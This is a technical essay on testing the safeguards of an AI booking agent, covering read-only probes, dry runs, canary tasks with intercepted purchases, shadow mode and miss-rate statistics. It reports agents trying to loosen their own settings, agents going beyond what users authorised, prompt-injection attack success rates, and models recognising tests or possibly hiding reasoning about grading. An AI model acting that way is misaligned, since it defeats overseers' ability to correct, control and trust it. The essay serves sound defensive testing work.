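The booking agent's reviewer and confirmation prompt rely on facts about the travel agency's site that were true when somebody set up these safeguards. The tester can list these facts and pair each with a probe.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The button that charges the card reads "Pay" | The confirmation prompt never appears | Load the checkout page and read the button's label |
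| A summary with the date and price comes before the charge | The reviewer has nothing to compare with the traveller's instructions | Go as far as the last page before payment and look for the summary |
| A "refundable" fare brings a full refund within 24 hours | The reviewer approves purchases it should block | Fetch the fare rules and compare them with a stored copy |
| Travel insurance is off unless the customer ticks a box | The traveller pays for insurance nobody asked for | Read the starting state of each checkbox |
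| The price in the search results is the full price | A $390 fare costs $430 at checkout, over the traveller's limit | Compare the search price with the checkout total |

A script can run all five without any dangerous proposals or a spending budget. When a probe finds a difference, the tester also knows what to repair. For example, if the button now reads "Book now", the rule that triggers the prompt has to change. Some differences are harmless. A script looking for exactly "Pay" will raise an alarm at "Pay now", although a prompt triggered by any label containing "Pay" would still appear.

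Only the fare rules are likely to be on a public page. The other probes need a flight in the basket, a passenger's name and perhaps a login. Entering those details creates a draft booking, so these probes already write data to the service.

Much of what people do on websites is reading. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 agent tasks on 136 live sites. Of the 20 sample tasks printed in the paper, 18 involve searching, browsing, calculating or looking something up, such as the baggage allowance on Qatar Airways or the identification Amtrak requires. The other two involve making a meme and solving a chess puzzle. None involves paying for anything, sending a message or cancelling a booking. Running tasks like these every day would show whether the agent can still find the baggage rules, but not whether the reviewer would stop a wrong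 purchase. Testing the reviewer on a live site requires a way to block the last step of the purchase.

Online-Mind2Web also shows how quickly this sort of knowledge goes out of date. While preparing it, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from a collection published in 2023 and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They left out sites with captchas, which would also hinder a tester's probes.

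### When reading changes something

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, and every HTTP request specifies a method. GET normally fetches a page, and POST normally submits something. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), classes GET and a few other methods as "safe". *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) restates the definition, under which a client making a safe request "does not request or expect any change" to the state of whatever it is addressing.

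The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the server may do something else. The previous version of the standard, reproduced in the study notes *#19.1 HTTP method 共同研究會* (2022), states that a safe request can have harmful side effects and that the client is not accountable for them. For example, following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. The standard makes site owners responsible for keeping safe requests safe. If the address "page?do=delete" deletes something, the owner must disable that action for GET requests. But the protocol can't enforce this, and a client can't tell from the address whether the owner has complied.

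Google Web Accelerator sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that in May 2005, within days of its release, users of two web applications from the software company 37signals complained that their accounts had disappeared. 37signals traced the deletions to the accelerator. Its applications performed some deletions through ordinary links, so fetching those links deleted the data.

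Google had tried to prevent this by skipping links that contained a question mark, on the theory that links which perform an action usually have one. Marissa Mayer, a Google director, conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should technically use buttons, but pointed out that many sites depart from the standards. Under the standard of the time, GET requests only "SHOULD NOT" take actions, and Willison (2005) noted in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this phrase officially allows exceptions for valid reasons.

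Web Accelerator did its damage inside password-protected applications because it ran in the browsers of people who had already logged in. A probe that logs in to a travel account has the same access. It should request only addresses on a fixed list, not every link it finds, and should first run on a test account with nothing valuable in it. Even then, a request can have effects that the tester doesn't see. One developer who commented on Fried's post had built systems in which opening a record for editing locked it for everyone else. A travel site could similarly hold a seat whenever a visitor opens the checkout page, and a probe that ran every few minutes might keep that seat off sale all day.

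A tester can't ensure that a probe is read-only by allowing GET and blocking POST. Many sites use POST for searches that are too long to fit in an address, according to Reschke and colleagues, and an outsider can't tell such a search from a request that changes something. Blocking POST might stop the tester from searching for fares, while a badly built GET link could still cancel a trip. The QUERY method, a proposed standard since June 2026, gives sites a safe method for searches, but it will help testers only on sites that adopt it.

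Probes also add to the provider's traffic. Fielding discourages automated programs from posing as other software and asks that they send a contact address, so that a site's staff can reach the person responsible if something goes wrong. A tester who follows this advice may get less realistic results, because a site that recognises the probe may show it a different page from the one the booking agent sees.

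### Read-only and destructive labels on tools

Some agents call tools directly instead of clicking through web pages. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and its developer can attach short labels describing what each one does. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines four:

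| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may change or destroy data. A tester could use the labels to build a probe that calls only read-only tools, or to decide which real tools an agent may call during a replay of a recorded session.

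Neither should rely on the labels alone. Under the specification, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Many servers have no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers explains that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For guarantees, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing. A tester could also use a login that the provider has restricted to reading, so that the service refuses any write.

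Labels can mislead even when the developer is honest, because none of the four shows whether anyone can undo the action. A tool that buys a non-refundable ticket adds a booking and deletes nothing, so its developer could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false. A safeguard that asks for confirmation only before actions labeled destructive would then let the purchase through.

A tester can still check for changed labels by fetching the list of tools at intervals and comparing it with a stored copy. This also reveals new tools, but not a change in how a tool behaves under the same label.

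### What a dry run checks

Services for software developers often have a dry-run option, but the name covers checks of very different depth.

| Option | What it checks | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| DryRun on Amazon EC2, which rents out servers | Whether the caller has permission | The operation, and any obstacle other than permission |
| DryRun on AWS KMS, which manages encryption keys | Permission and the request's parameters | The operation on the key |
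| Google's `validate_only` field | Whether the request is valid | Carrying out the request |
| Server-side dry run in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines | Permission, validity and the system's own admission rules | Saving the change, and everything that would follow from it |

The EC2 option can test one kind of safeguard, a limit on permissions. Suppose a company's agent manages rented servers and must never be able to delete one. The tester sends a deletion request with the agent's credentials and DryRun switched on. According to AWS's *dryRun*, the reply is "UnauthorizedOperation" if the caller lacks permission and "DryRunOperation" if the caller has it. The first reply means the limit works, and the second means it has failed, but the server is still running either way. Both replies arrive as errors, so a test script that counts every error as a refusal would report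 that the limit works even when it has failed.

Testing an automated reviewer takes more work, because the service's check doesn't involve the reviewer. The tester has to let the agent propose an action and let the reviewer decide. Software that the agent can't change then has to add the dry-run flag to whatever the reviewer approves, so that a deletion the reviewer fails to block is only a dry run.

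This arrangement is safe only if the flag works. In *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service to only validate*, a question on Google's developer forum, Maia (2021) describes a program for managing advertisements that changed real advertising data even though `validate_only` was set to true. Maia had set the flag on the object that connects to the service, and Google's support staff replied that it belongs on the request that makes the changes. A safeguard test with the same mistake would actually perform every action the reviewer missed.

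Testers should therefore try the flag first on a disposable resource, then check the service to confirm that nothing has changed. The IT company Classmethod did this in *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026), when Amazon added a dry run to Kinesis, its data streaming service, in September 2026. Classmethod created a small stream for the trial and checked whether the stream stayed empty.

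Dry runs can also cost money and interfere with real work. AWS bills a KMS dry run as a normal request and counts it towards the customer's request limit. A large batch of tests could use up that limit and delay the customer's real requests.

Dry-run support is uneven even within one company. AIP's *Required change validation* describes Google's API design rules as requiring the `validate_only` field only for changes to one class of resources. The booking agent has no such field because it works by clicking on web pages. The nearest equivalent is the summary page before payment, which shows the date and the price but not whether the bank will accept the card. If the travel agency offered a dry run through an API, it might confirm that a seat was available at $390, but the seat could still sell out before the real request arrived.

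### From an unchanged page to a working safeguard

Even if all five probes find what the tester expected, the safeguard may no longer work. The service can behave differently when the page is the same, and a safeguard that passed its last test can fail the next one even if the service behaves the same.

The page may stay the same when the effect of the action changes. For example, the travel agency could change its billing software to refund cancelled fares as travel credit before anyone updates the fare rules. The probe would read the rules correctly, but the reviewer would approve purchases based on a refund policy that no longer applies.

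A safeguard on the page may also not cover every way of triggering the action. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned that the accelerator bypassed the "Are you sure you want to delete this?" prompts that web developers could put on delete links, and performed the deletion anyway. The prompt ran in the user's browser when somebody clicked, but the accelerator sent its request straight to the server. A probe looking for the prompt would still have found it. The travel agency's summary page could have the same weakness if an agent can send the payment request without opening the page.

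Like a test account, the probe may see a different page from the one customers see. Probes also miss changes that nobody thought to look for. If the agency adds a "Book again" button to its list of past trips, and that button charges the saved card at once, all five probes will still pass.

Even if the service is unchanged, the safeguard may have changed. The five probes would not detect this, because none of them gives the reviewer a proposal to judge. If the developer moved the reviewer to a new model last week, the reviewer's miss rate could have doubled without changing any probe's result.

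A failed probe is therefore more informative than a passed one. It shows that something the last test depended on is no longer true, although it doesn't prove that the safeguard has stopped working. Because probes take little effort, a tester can run them far more often than full tests and use a failure to decide what to test next. If the button has a new label, the tester can check whether the confirmation prompt still appears. If the fare rules have changed, the tester can repeat the refund check on the test account.

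## Canary tasks with the last step blocked

A canary task is a planted task with a known right answer, which the tester runs at intervals to see whether the safeguard still responds correctly. Unlike a read-only probe, it gives the reviewer something to judge. For the booking agent, the task might be an attempt to buy a ticket for 14 April for a traveller who asked for 14 March. The right answer is to block the purchase.

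A canary task differs from a canary release, in which a software company gives a new version to a small share of its real users and watches for faults before everyone else gets it. Both names come from the caged birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Faults in a canary release can harm the first users. If the new version pays for the wrong flight, for example, one of them loses the money. A canary task avoids this risk because it isn't done for a real customer.

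A canary task needs a known right answer, a real chance of failing and a harmless end. The right answer can be hard to settle. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. One command involved a settings file where many developers keep secret keys. It was dangerous for those developers and much less so for others, and players couldn't tell from the prompt which case applied. This prompt and several others caused arguments about the right answer.

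Testers can avoid such arguments by planting only clear cases, but these are probably easier to judge than the average real one. A miss rate measured on clear canaries is therefore more useful for comparing this month's run with last month's than for predicting misses on real work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) by contrast gave the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's intent was clear but the exact target or the size of the risk was not.

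### Intercepting the commit step

One way to make the last step harmless is interception, which blocks the request that commits the action on the tester's side. *ClawBench* does this for 153 tasks on 144 live sites, such as applying for a flat on Zillow or sending a meeting poll on Doodle. For each task, a person completes the workflow by hand in a browser that records every request. The person then identifies the request that commits the action and writes down its address pattern, HTTP method and required fields.

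While an agent works on the task, software attached to the browser compares each outgoing request with a description of the one that would complete the task. If a request matches, the software saves a copy, blocks the request and shuts the agent down. All other requests go to the real site, including searches, logins and the data the agent types into forms, so the agent uses the current version of the site until the last click.

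Shutting the agent down keeps it from looking for another way to pay. The agent also has to stay inside the browser, since the interceptor can't detect requests sent any other way. *ClawBench* blocks commands such as `curl`, which would contact the site directly.

Two checks support the method. *ClawBench* reports that in human runs of all 153 tasks, the interceptor blocked every commit step and no ordinary navigation. The researchers also checked the requests that got through in 1,224 agent runs with eight models. Apart from the commit steps, the agents' browsers had sent 177,687 requests of the types that can change data. Almost 99% were advertising, tracking, bot checks or searches that used POST. Another 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these by hand and found draft checkouts, price quotes and payment forms loading, but no completed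 action. The keyword search could have missed a commit step with an uninformative address.

*ClawBench* calls the arrangement a "task-scoped safety envelope" and says that it does not make browsing in general free of side effects. It protects only against the request that someone identified in advance for each task. The benchmark therefore leaves out payments with no safe point to intercept, sites that demand a phone code or a government ID, uncontrolled account changes, and chains of irreversible steps.

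It also has a gap at the payment step, where the booking agent would need it most. For tasks behind a payment wall, *ClawBench* uses a placeholder pattern that no request can match. The agent has only a fake card, so the payment should fail anyway, and the run continues until time is up. At least 37 of the 153 published task definitions contain this placeholder, including the bookings on Airbnb, Booking.com and Spirit Airlines. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but a tester who copied one of these definitions and added a working card would have no interceptor to block the payment.

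### Recording a miss without harm

*ClawBench* measures whether agents can finish a task. To test a safeguard instead, the tester puts the interceptor behind it. The agent proposes the purchase, the reviewer and the confirmation prompt decide, and the interceptor stands between their decision and the travel agency. What a result means depends on the canary:

| What happens | Dangerous canary (14 April) | Harmless canary (14 March) |
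|---|---|---|
| The safeguard blocks the purchase | Correct | False alarm |
| The purchase request reaches the interceptor | Miss, without harm | Correct |
| Nobody ever proposes the purchase | No result | No result |

The interceptor's copy of a missed request also shows what the agent would have bought, down to the passenger's name and the fare.

The tester can't wait for the agent to pick the wrong month by itself. The tester can instead tell the agent to book 14 April and show the reviewer a request for 14 March, or leave the agent out and have a script click through the booking. A script reaches the last page almost every time, while an agent often doesn't. Only 111 of the 1,224 runs in *ClawBench* triggered the interceptor. Placeholders and bot checks explain some of the rest, but agents also stopped short. In 7 of 26 failed runs that the researchers read closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6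 did everything except press the final button.

Newer models get further. On a later set of 130 tasks, GLM-5.1 triggered *ClawBench*'s interceptor in 48.5% of runs, though the software around the model was also different. Even then, about half of a tester's canaries would never reach the reviewer. It makes sense to measure the miss rate with a script and use an agent for a smaller number of runs, because the agent may find a route nobody thought to script, such as a "Book again" button that skips the prompt.

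The interceptor can also fire too early. In a *ClawBench* run on the cosmetics site Soko Glam, it fired on a draft order with no street address, which the checkout page had sent while the agent was still typing. On DoorDash, it fired on a request that had no cart number and so couldn't have placed an order. A tester who counted these as misses would blame the reviewer for purchases it never got to assess. Testers can avoid this error by reading the saved request before scoring the run.

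### How much can still leak

If an interceptor lets through a fraction *p* of the commit steps that reach it, the chance that it blocks 153 in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>153</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.9%. So 153 straight successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a leak rate of up to about 1.9%. If the 153 included the tasks with placeholder patterns, at most 116 were real blocks, and the limit rises to about 2.5%.

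If a tester runs 1,000 dangerous proposals past a reviewer that misses 17% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its own reviewer, 170 will get through. At $400 a fare, those would cost $68,000 without an interceptor. With an interceptor that leaks 1.9%, up to about three purchases could go through, costing roughly $1,300. To expect fewer than one purchase, the tester would need an interceptor that had already blocked about 510 attempts without a miss.

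This calculation assumes that leaks are random, which is unlikely on a single site. The 153 tasks covered 144 sites, each with its own description of the commit step. A correct description for the travel agency will probably catch all 170 purchases, but a wrong one may catch none, so an average of three leaks is misleading. The tester should check the test account's order history after the first miss and stop the run if it shows a real booking.

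The descriptions may also match agents' requests less reliably than they matched those of the people in the validation. Those people followed the route they had used to write the description, so a match was expected, but an agent can take another route. In *ClawBench*, agents that met obstacles on Uber Eats moved to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes, and one Zillow application turned into a contact message on viewit.ca, a different rental site. A description written for Zillow can't match a request to viewit.ca. While trying to fill in a Doodle calendar, GPT-5.4 stopped using the buttons and injected about a dozen pieces of its own code into the page. If an agent did that at a checkout, its request might not resemble the one a click would send.

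Limiting the agent to the travel agency's own site deals with the first problem but not with drift. If the agency moves its payments to a new address, the interceptor will still be checking for the old one. A change that calls for a retest can therefore disable the protection the retest depends on.

A stricter interceptor would reverse the rule once the agent reaches the last page before payment, blocking every request that isn't on a list of known harmless ones. A request to an unfamiliar payment address would then end the test instead of buying a ticket. More runs will fail for trivial reasons, such as a new advertising tracker, but those failures only waste time. For purchases, a card that can't pay is a good second barrier, as long as the checkout page accepts its number. Messages have no comparable barrier because they are sent as soon as the request is.

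### Changing only what the reviewer sees

The second way to keep the test harmless is to change only the text the reviewer sees, so that it describes a dangerous action, and leave the actual action as it was. If the reviewer approves, the original harmless action runs. This method needs no interceptor because nobody proposes the dangerous action to the service.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment of this kind. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the coding agent in a prepared environment and approved or refused its commands when prompted. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt never ran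 the dangerous command, because the software changed only the text. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

The people refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it had allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in a complete table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
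|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column of commands that the reviewer allowed matters for the booking agent, where the confirmation prompt comes second and would have to catch the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. In this experiment, people caught 6 of those 116, so adding the prompt would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. This may understate the prompt's benefit, because people who saw only the commands that the reviewer allowed would get far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

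The number of prompts did seem to matter. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts people saw before a dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Either way, a canary placed early in a session would overstate how well a confirmation prompt works later on.

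It is uncertain how well these numbers apply outside the study. Like people using a test account, the testers had nothing to lose and knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more or less careful than real users. The company that ran the study also makes the automated reviewer, and it published the result in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The dangerous commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for both the testers and the reviewer to catch, but perhaps not equally so.

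In the game that scalex.dev describes, players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays and caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The players' task was to find threats, while the testers had code to write. The gap fits the idea that people can recognise many dangerous commands but mostly aren't looking for them, though the commands and the participants also differed.

Some evidence from real use is consistent with the study. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

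A traveller who sees one prompt per trip may not respond to it the way a programmer who sees a hundred a day would. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent lays out before starting, so people do push back on rarer and larger decisions. To learn how travellers respond to the travel agency's prompt, a tester has to run the experiment on that prompt, showing "14 April" in place of "14 March" and recording what the traveller does.

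Doing this with real customers means deceiving them, and someone has to tell them afterwards. If the traveller accepts the false prompt, the software must also show the true one before anything is bought. If the traveller refuses, it must not cancel a booking they still want. Using paid testers or staff who have agreed to occasional checks avoids most of these complications.

The method also works on an automated reviewer. The tester gives it a false proposal and discards the verdict. But changing the text tests only the judgement of whoever reads it. If the travel agency renames its button and the confirmation prompt stops appearing, the tester has no prompt to change and may notice only a gap in the records. With interception, the purchase reaches the interceptor without a confirmation, so the tester sees that the prompt has failed.

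### Recognising a planted task

A model that recognises a canary as a test may treat it differently from real work, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI has studied how often its models write about grading or oversight outside the scenario they are given. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stretch included no safety training and none of those tests.

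In real use such remarks are rare. Manual checks confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The difference from the tests suggests that a strange canary will provoke thoughts that an ordinary booking doesn't. It doesn't prove that models can tell tests from real use, because the tests were odd scenarios, some of which mentioned review boards and capability thresholds, and a model may wonder about oversight just because the scenario raises it.

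It is also hard to predict how a model's behaviour will change when it suspects a test, and it may not improve. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers. Its reasoning about oversight increased during training, but its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started. A tester therefore can't correct for the model's suspicion by subtracting a few points from the score.

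Searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough either. In another test, about falsifying a log, the share of samples with such reasoning fell from 54.9% at a late stage of that training to 2.7% in the released model, while the misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well or learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded.

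The problem is narrower for safeguards than for agents. A fixed rule or a permission limit can't recognise a test, and if a script clicks through the booking, no agent is present to become suspicious. Only the automated reviewer, which is a language model, might recognise the test. If it sees only the traveller's instructions and the proposed purchase, it has fewer clues than an agent that has browsed the site for ten minutes.

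The clues the reviewer does get should look ordinary. Every run of *ClawBench* uses the same invented customer, Alex Green, with a fresh disposable email address, and one task asks for a code repository called "openclaw-agent-benchmark", which plainly hints at a test. If customers give permission, a tester can check for such hints by mixing canaries with real proposals and asking a separate copy of the reviewer's model to sort them. If the copy does no better than chance, obvious giveaways are unlikely, though the model might still react to something it doesn't report when asked. Replay uses recorded sessions, which need less invention.

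### Canaries that cannot fail

A safeguard can also pass a canary because the agent never reaches the step the safeguard should block. Suppose the travel agency adds a captcha to its login page and the agent gets stuck there every morning. No purchase reaches the interceptor, so the tester's chart shows a pass every day. This is a real possibility, since *ClawBench* reports bot checks in 8 of the 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs it examined closely.

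Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, describe such an empty pass in Dispach, their own system for running agents. Their test used six hostile web pages written to trick an agent into harmful actions, which a gate was supposed to block. Three runs on two models ended with no harmful action. But the models had never attempted one, so the software never consulted the gate, and the score would have been the same without it.

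Their main experiment avoids this by counting attempts as well as outcomes. Agents in Dispach can edit their own settings, but a check in the editing tool blocks changes to six of these settings, such as where the agent may write files and who may send it messages. The researchers gave agents everyday requests that an agent could satisfy by loosening one of these limits, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. Without any protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. With the check in place, two models saved no forbidden changes in 167 cases, though they attempted to in 65 of them.

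For a fixed rule like this one, the result of zero follows from the code, as Hossain and Mahmud point out, and the 65 attempts show that the rule was in use. For an automated reviewer, the number of attempts also determines how much the tester learns. Zero misses in 167 dangerous proposals would put the miss rate below about 1.8% at 95% confidence, but zero misses in 65 would only put it below about 4.5%. The other 102 cases provide no information about the reviewer.

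The general remedy is a positive control, a run in which the harmful outcome is expected to occur. Before calling any model, Hossain and Mahmud's software wrote each forbidden setting to a scratch copy with the check switched off, then read it back to confirm that the change could take effect. For the booking agent, the tester runs the dangerous canary with the reviewer and the prompt switched off and checks that the purchase request reaches the interceptor. If it doesn't, a later pass is not evidence that the safeguards work. This run is the riskiest because only the interceptor keeps the request from reaching the travel agency, so it should use a card that can't pay.

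A comparison commissioned by Anthropic shows what a control can add to a score. The testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. In each attack, instructions hidden in the material an agent reads tell it to do something harmful.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
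| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks is better for a customer, who cares only about how many attacks get through. But it reveals little about how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves and left the reviewer hardly anything to catch. Codex's worse score is more informative, because it shows that its reviewer, with related protections, stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. To learn as much about Anthropic's reviewer, a tester would need to use stronger attacks or insert the harmful commands directly.

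The test software can also spoil a canary in less visible ways. Hossain and Mahmud recorded what their system sent to the models and found that, after an agent's first action, the system placed the user's request after the actions taken in response to it. As a result, 23 of 36 replies from one Claude model included a remark that the change had been made before the user asked for it. The ordinary transcripts did not show the fault. A reviewer that receives the traveller's instructions in the wrong order, or not at all, might block every canary for a reason unrelated to the date.

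### Tuning to the canaries

When the safeguard misses a canary, the developer fixes the problem. After enough rounds, the safeguard catches every canary in the set but may be no better at catching anything else. OpenAI describes a more general version of this cycle, in which developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into tests and then improve the model against them. It is concerned that this process could favour models that misbehave only where nobody is watching.

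A safeguard can fit its canaries closely even without repeated tuning, if the same person writes both. In one part of their experiment, Hossain and Mahmud replaced the check with a written prohibition in the agent's instructions. They tried two wordings, one that named the forbidden settings and one that described the forbidden effects, against requests of both kinds. The figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna:

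| Protection | Forbidden changes when the request names the setting | When the request only describes a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prohibition that names the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prohibition that describes the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each wording stopped the requests that shared its vocabulary and had no measurable effect on the others. A tester who used only the first kind of request would have reported that the first prohibition worked perfectly. There were only six requests of each kind, repeated several times, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. If the travel agency's reviewer is instructed to block "bookings on the wrong date", some canaries should make the request without mentioning a date. For example, the traveller might ask to arrive the evening before a sister's wedding, having given the day of the wedding in an earlier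 message.

Keeping some canaries secret from the people who improve the safeguard makes the test fairer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks on Anthropic's automated reviewer, shared some and held others back. Anthropic used the shared attacks to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Of the attacks held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, which Anthropic could not have learned by testing on the shared ones alone.

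A secret set of canaries stops working as a secret test if its results keep guiding changes to the safeguard, even if nobody reveals the tasks. Each canary that leads to a fix therefore has to move to the shared set, and somebody has to write a new one. This makes drift harder to measure, since a higher miss rate may mean only that the new canaries are harder. The simplest way to check is to run the old version of the safeguard on the new canaries too. If the old version also does worse on them, the canaries have become harder, but if only the current version does worse, the safeguard has deteriorated.

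## Scoring proposed actions in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent or safeguard under test handles real requests, and software records what it would do without letting its decisions take effect. Canary tasks have to be invented, and even a good one may differ from what customers really ask for. Suppose the booking agent's developer wants to move the reviewer to a new model. The new reviewer gets a copy of every proposed purchase, but the old one still decides which purchases go through, because a safeguard in shadow mode can't block anything. If the new reviewer would block a ticket for 14 April, the software records that decision without affecting the traveller's booking.

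An agent can run in shadow mode too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes running an agent on real inputs while blocking writes to outside systems and irreversible actions, then using the records of the run to build later tests. For example, a human travel agent could book a trip while the AI agent worked on the same request and recorded which ticket it would buy. The AI agent would still load pages from the live site, so it would need an interceptor to block the purchase at checkout.

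Unlike shadow mode, canary releases and A/B tests send some real users through the new version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, advises starting most safety-critical network systems in shadow mode and moving to those tests only after limiting the risk.

### Previews and disposable targets

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for teams whose automated workflows change code repositories, divides the path to full autonomy into four stages. A booking agent could follow the same path:

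| Stage | What the booking agent does | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | Lists the flights that fit the request | Whether it understood the request |
| Staged | Prepares a purchase, which the software displays instead of sending | Whether it would buy the right ticket |
| "Shadow evaluation" | Buys a ticket on a disposable copy of the service | Whether the purchase request works |
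| Direct writes | Buys a real ticket | What happens to the money |

Staged mode is shadow mode in the usual sense. GitHub's "shadow evaluation" is different because the agent's writes do take effect, though only on a copy that nobody relies on.

GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. A disposable target is needed when the write itself might go wrong. For example, if two copies of the booking agent handle the same request at once, each preview may look correct, and only a real write would show that the traveller ends up with two tickets. Staged mode is usually enough for testing a reviewer's judgement, since the reviewer decides before the service receives anything.

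### Turning records into error rates

Scoring a safeguard in shadow mode takes four steps:

1. Save the proposed action, along with everything the reviewer saw.
2. Run the reviewer and store its verdict at once, with the version of the model and its instructions.
3. Later, have somebody trustworthy decide whether the action was dangerous.
4. Compare the stored verdicts with those decisions and calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

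GitHub warns against reconstructing predictions from logs afterwards. By then the fare may have changed or the developer may have updated the model, and even the same model can produce a different result when run again.

GitHub also advises recording which person or program made each later correction, and whether to trust it. A traveller may cancel a ticket because they fell ill, rather than because the agent bought the wrong one. A traveller's approval is also weak evidence that an action was harmless, since most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A developer who counts every approved action as harmless will record a false alarm against a reviewer that correctly objects to one.

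Finding the misses takes the most work. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed payments, the reviewer let through 934, and 3 of those were dangerous. Someone checking a random 100 of the 934 would have about a 71% chance of finding none of the three. The developer can check a much larger sample or look for dangerous actions in complaints and refusals, though complaints and refusals will leave out any that nobody noticed.

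### Anthropic's test of its reviewer

Anthropic tested the automated reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code, on three sets of actions. Two came from employees' real sessions, and the third was synthetic. A tool call is a single request by the agent to use a tool, for example to run a command. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Size | Rate measured | After the fast filter | After both checks |
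|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. Anthropic does not say whether anyone confirmed that all 10,000 calls were harmless. If some of the 40 blocked calls were dangerous, the actual false alarm rate is lower.

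The miss rate is much less certain, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's miss rate on overeager actions runs from 9.4% to 29.7%.

Drift is also hard to detect with a sample this small. If the true miss rate doubled from 17% to 34% and the developer retested with 52 new cases, there would be only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two tests. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 100 cases in each test. If the old version is still available, running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

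An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing dangerous actions that everybody overlooked. If the reviewer also tends to overlook them, its true miss rate is above 17%.

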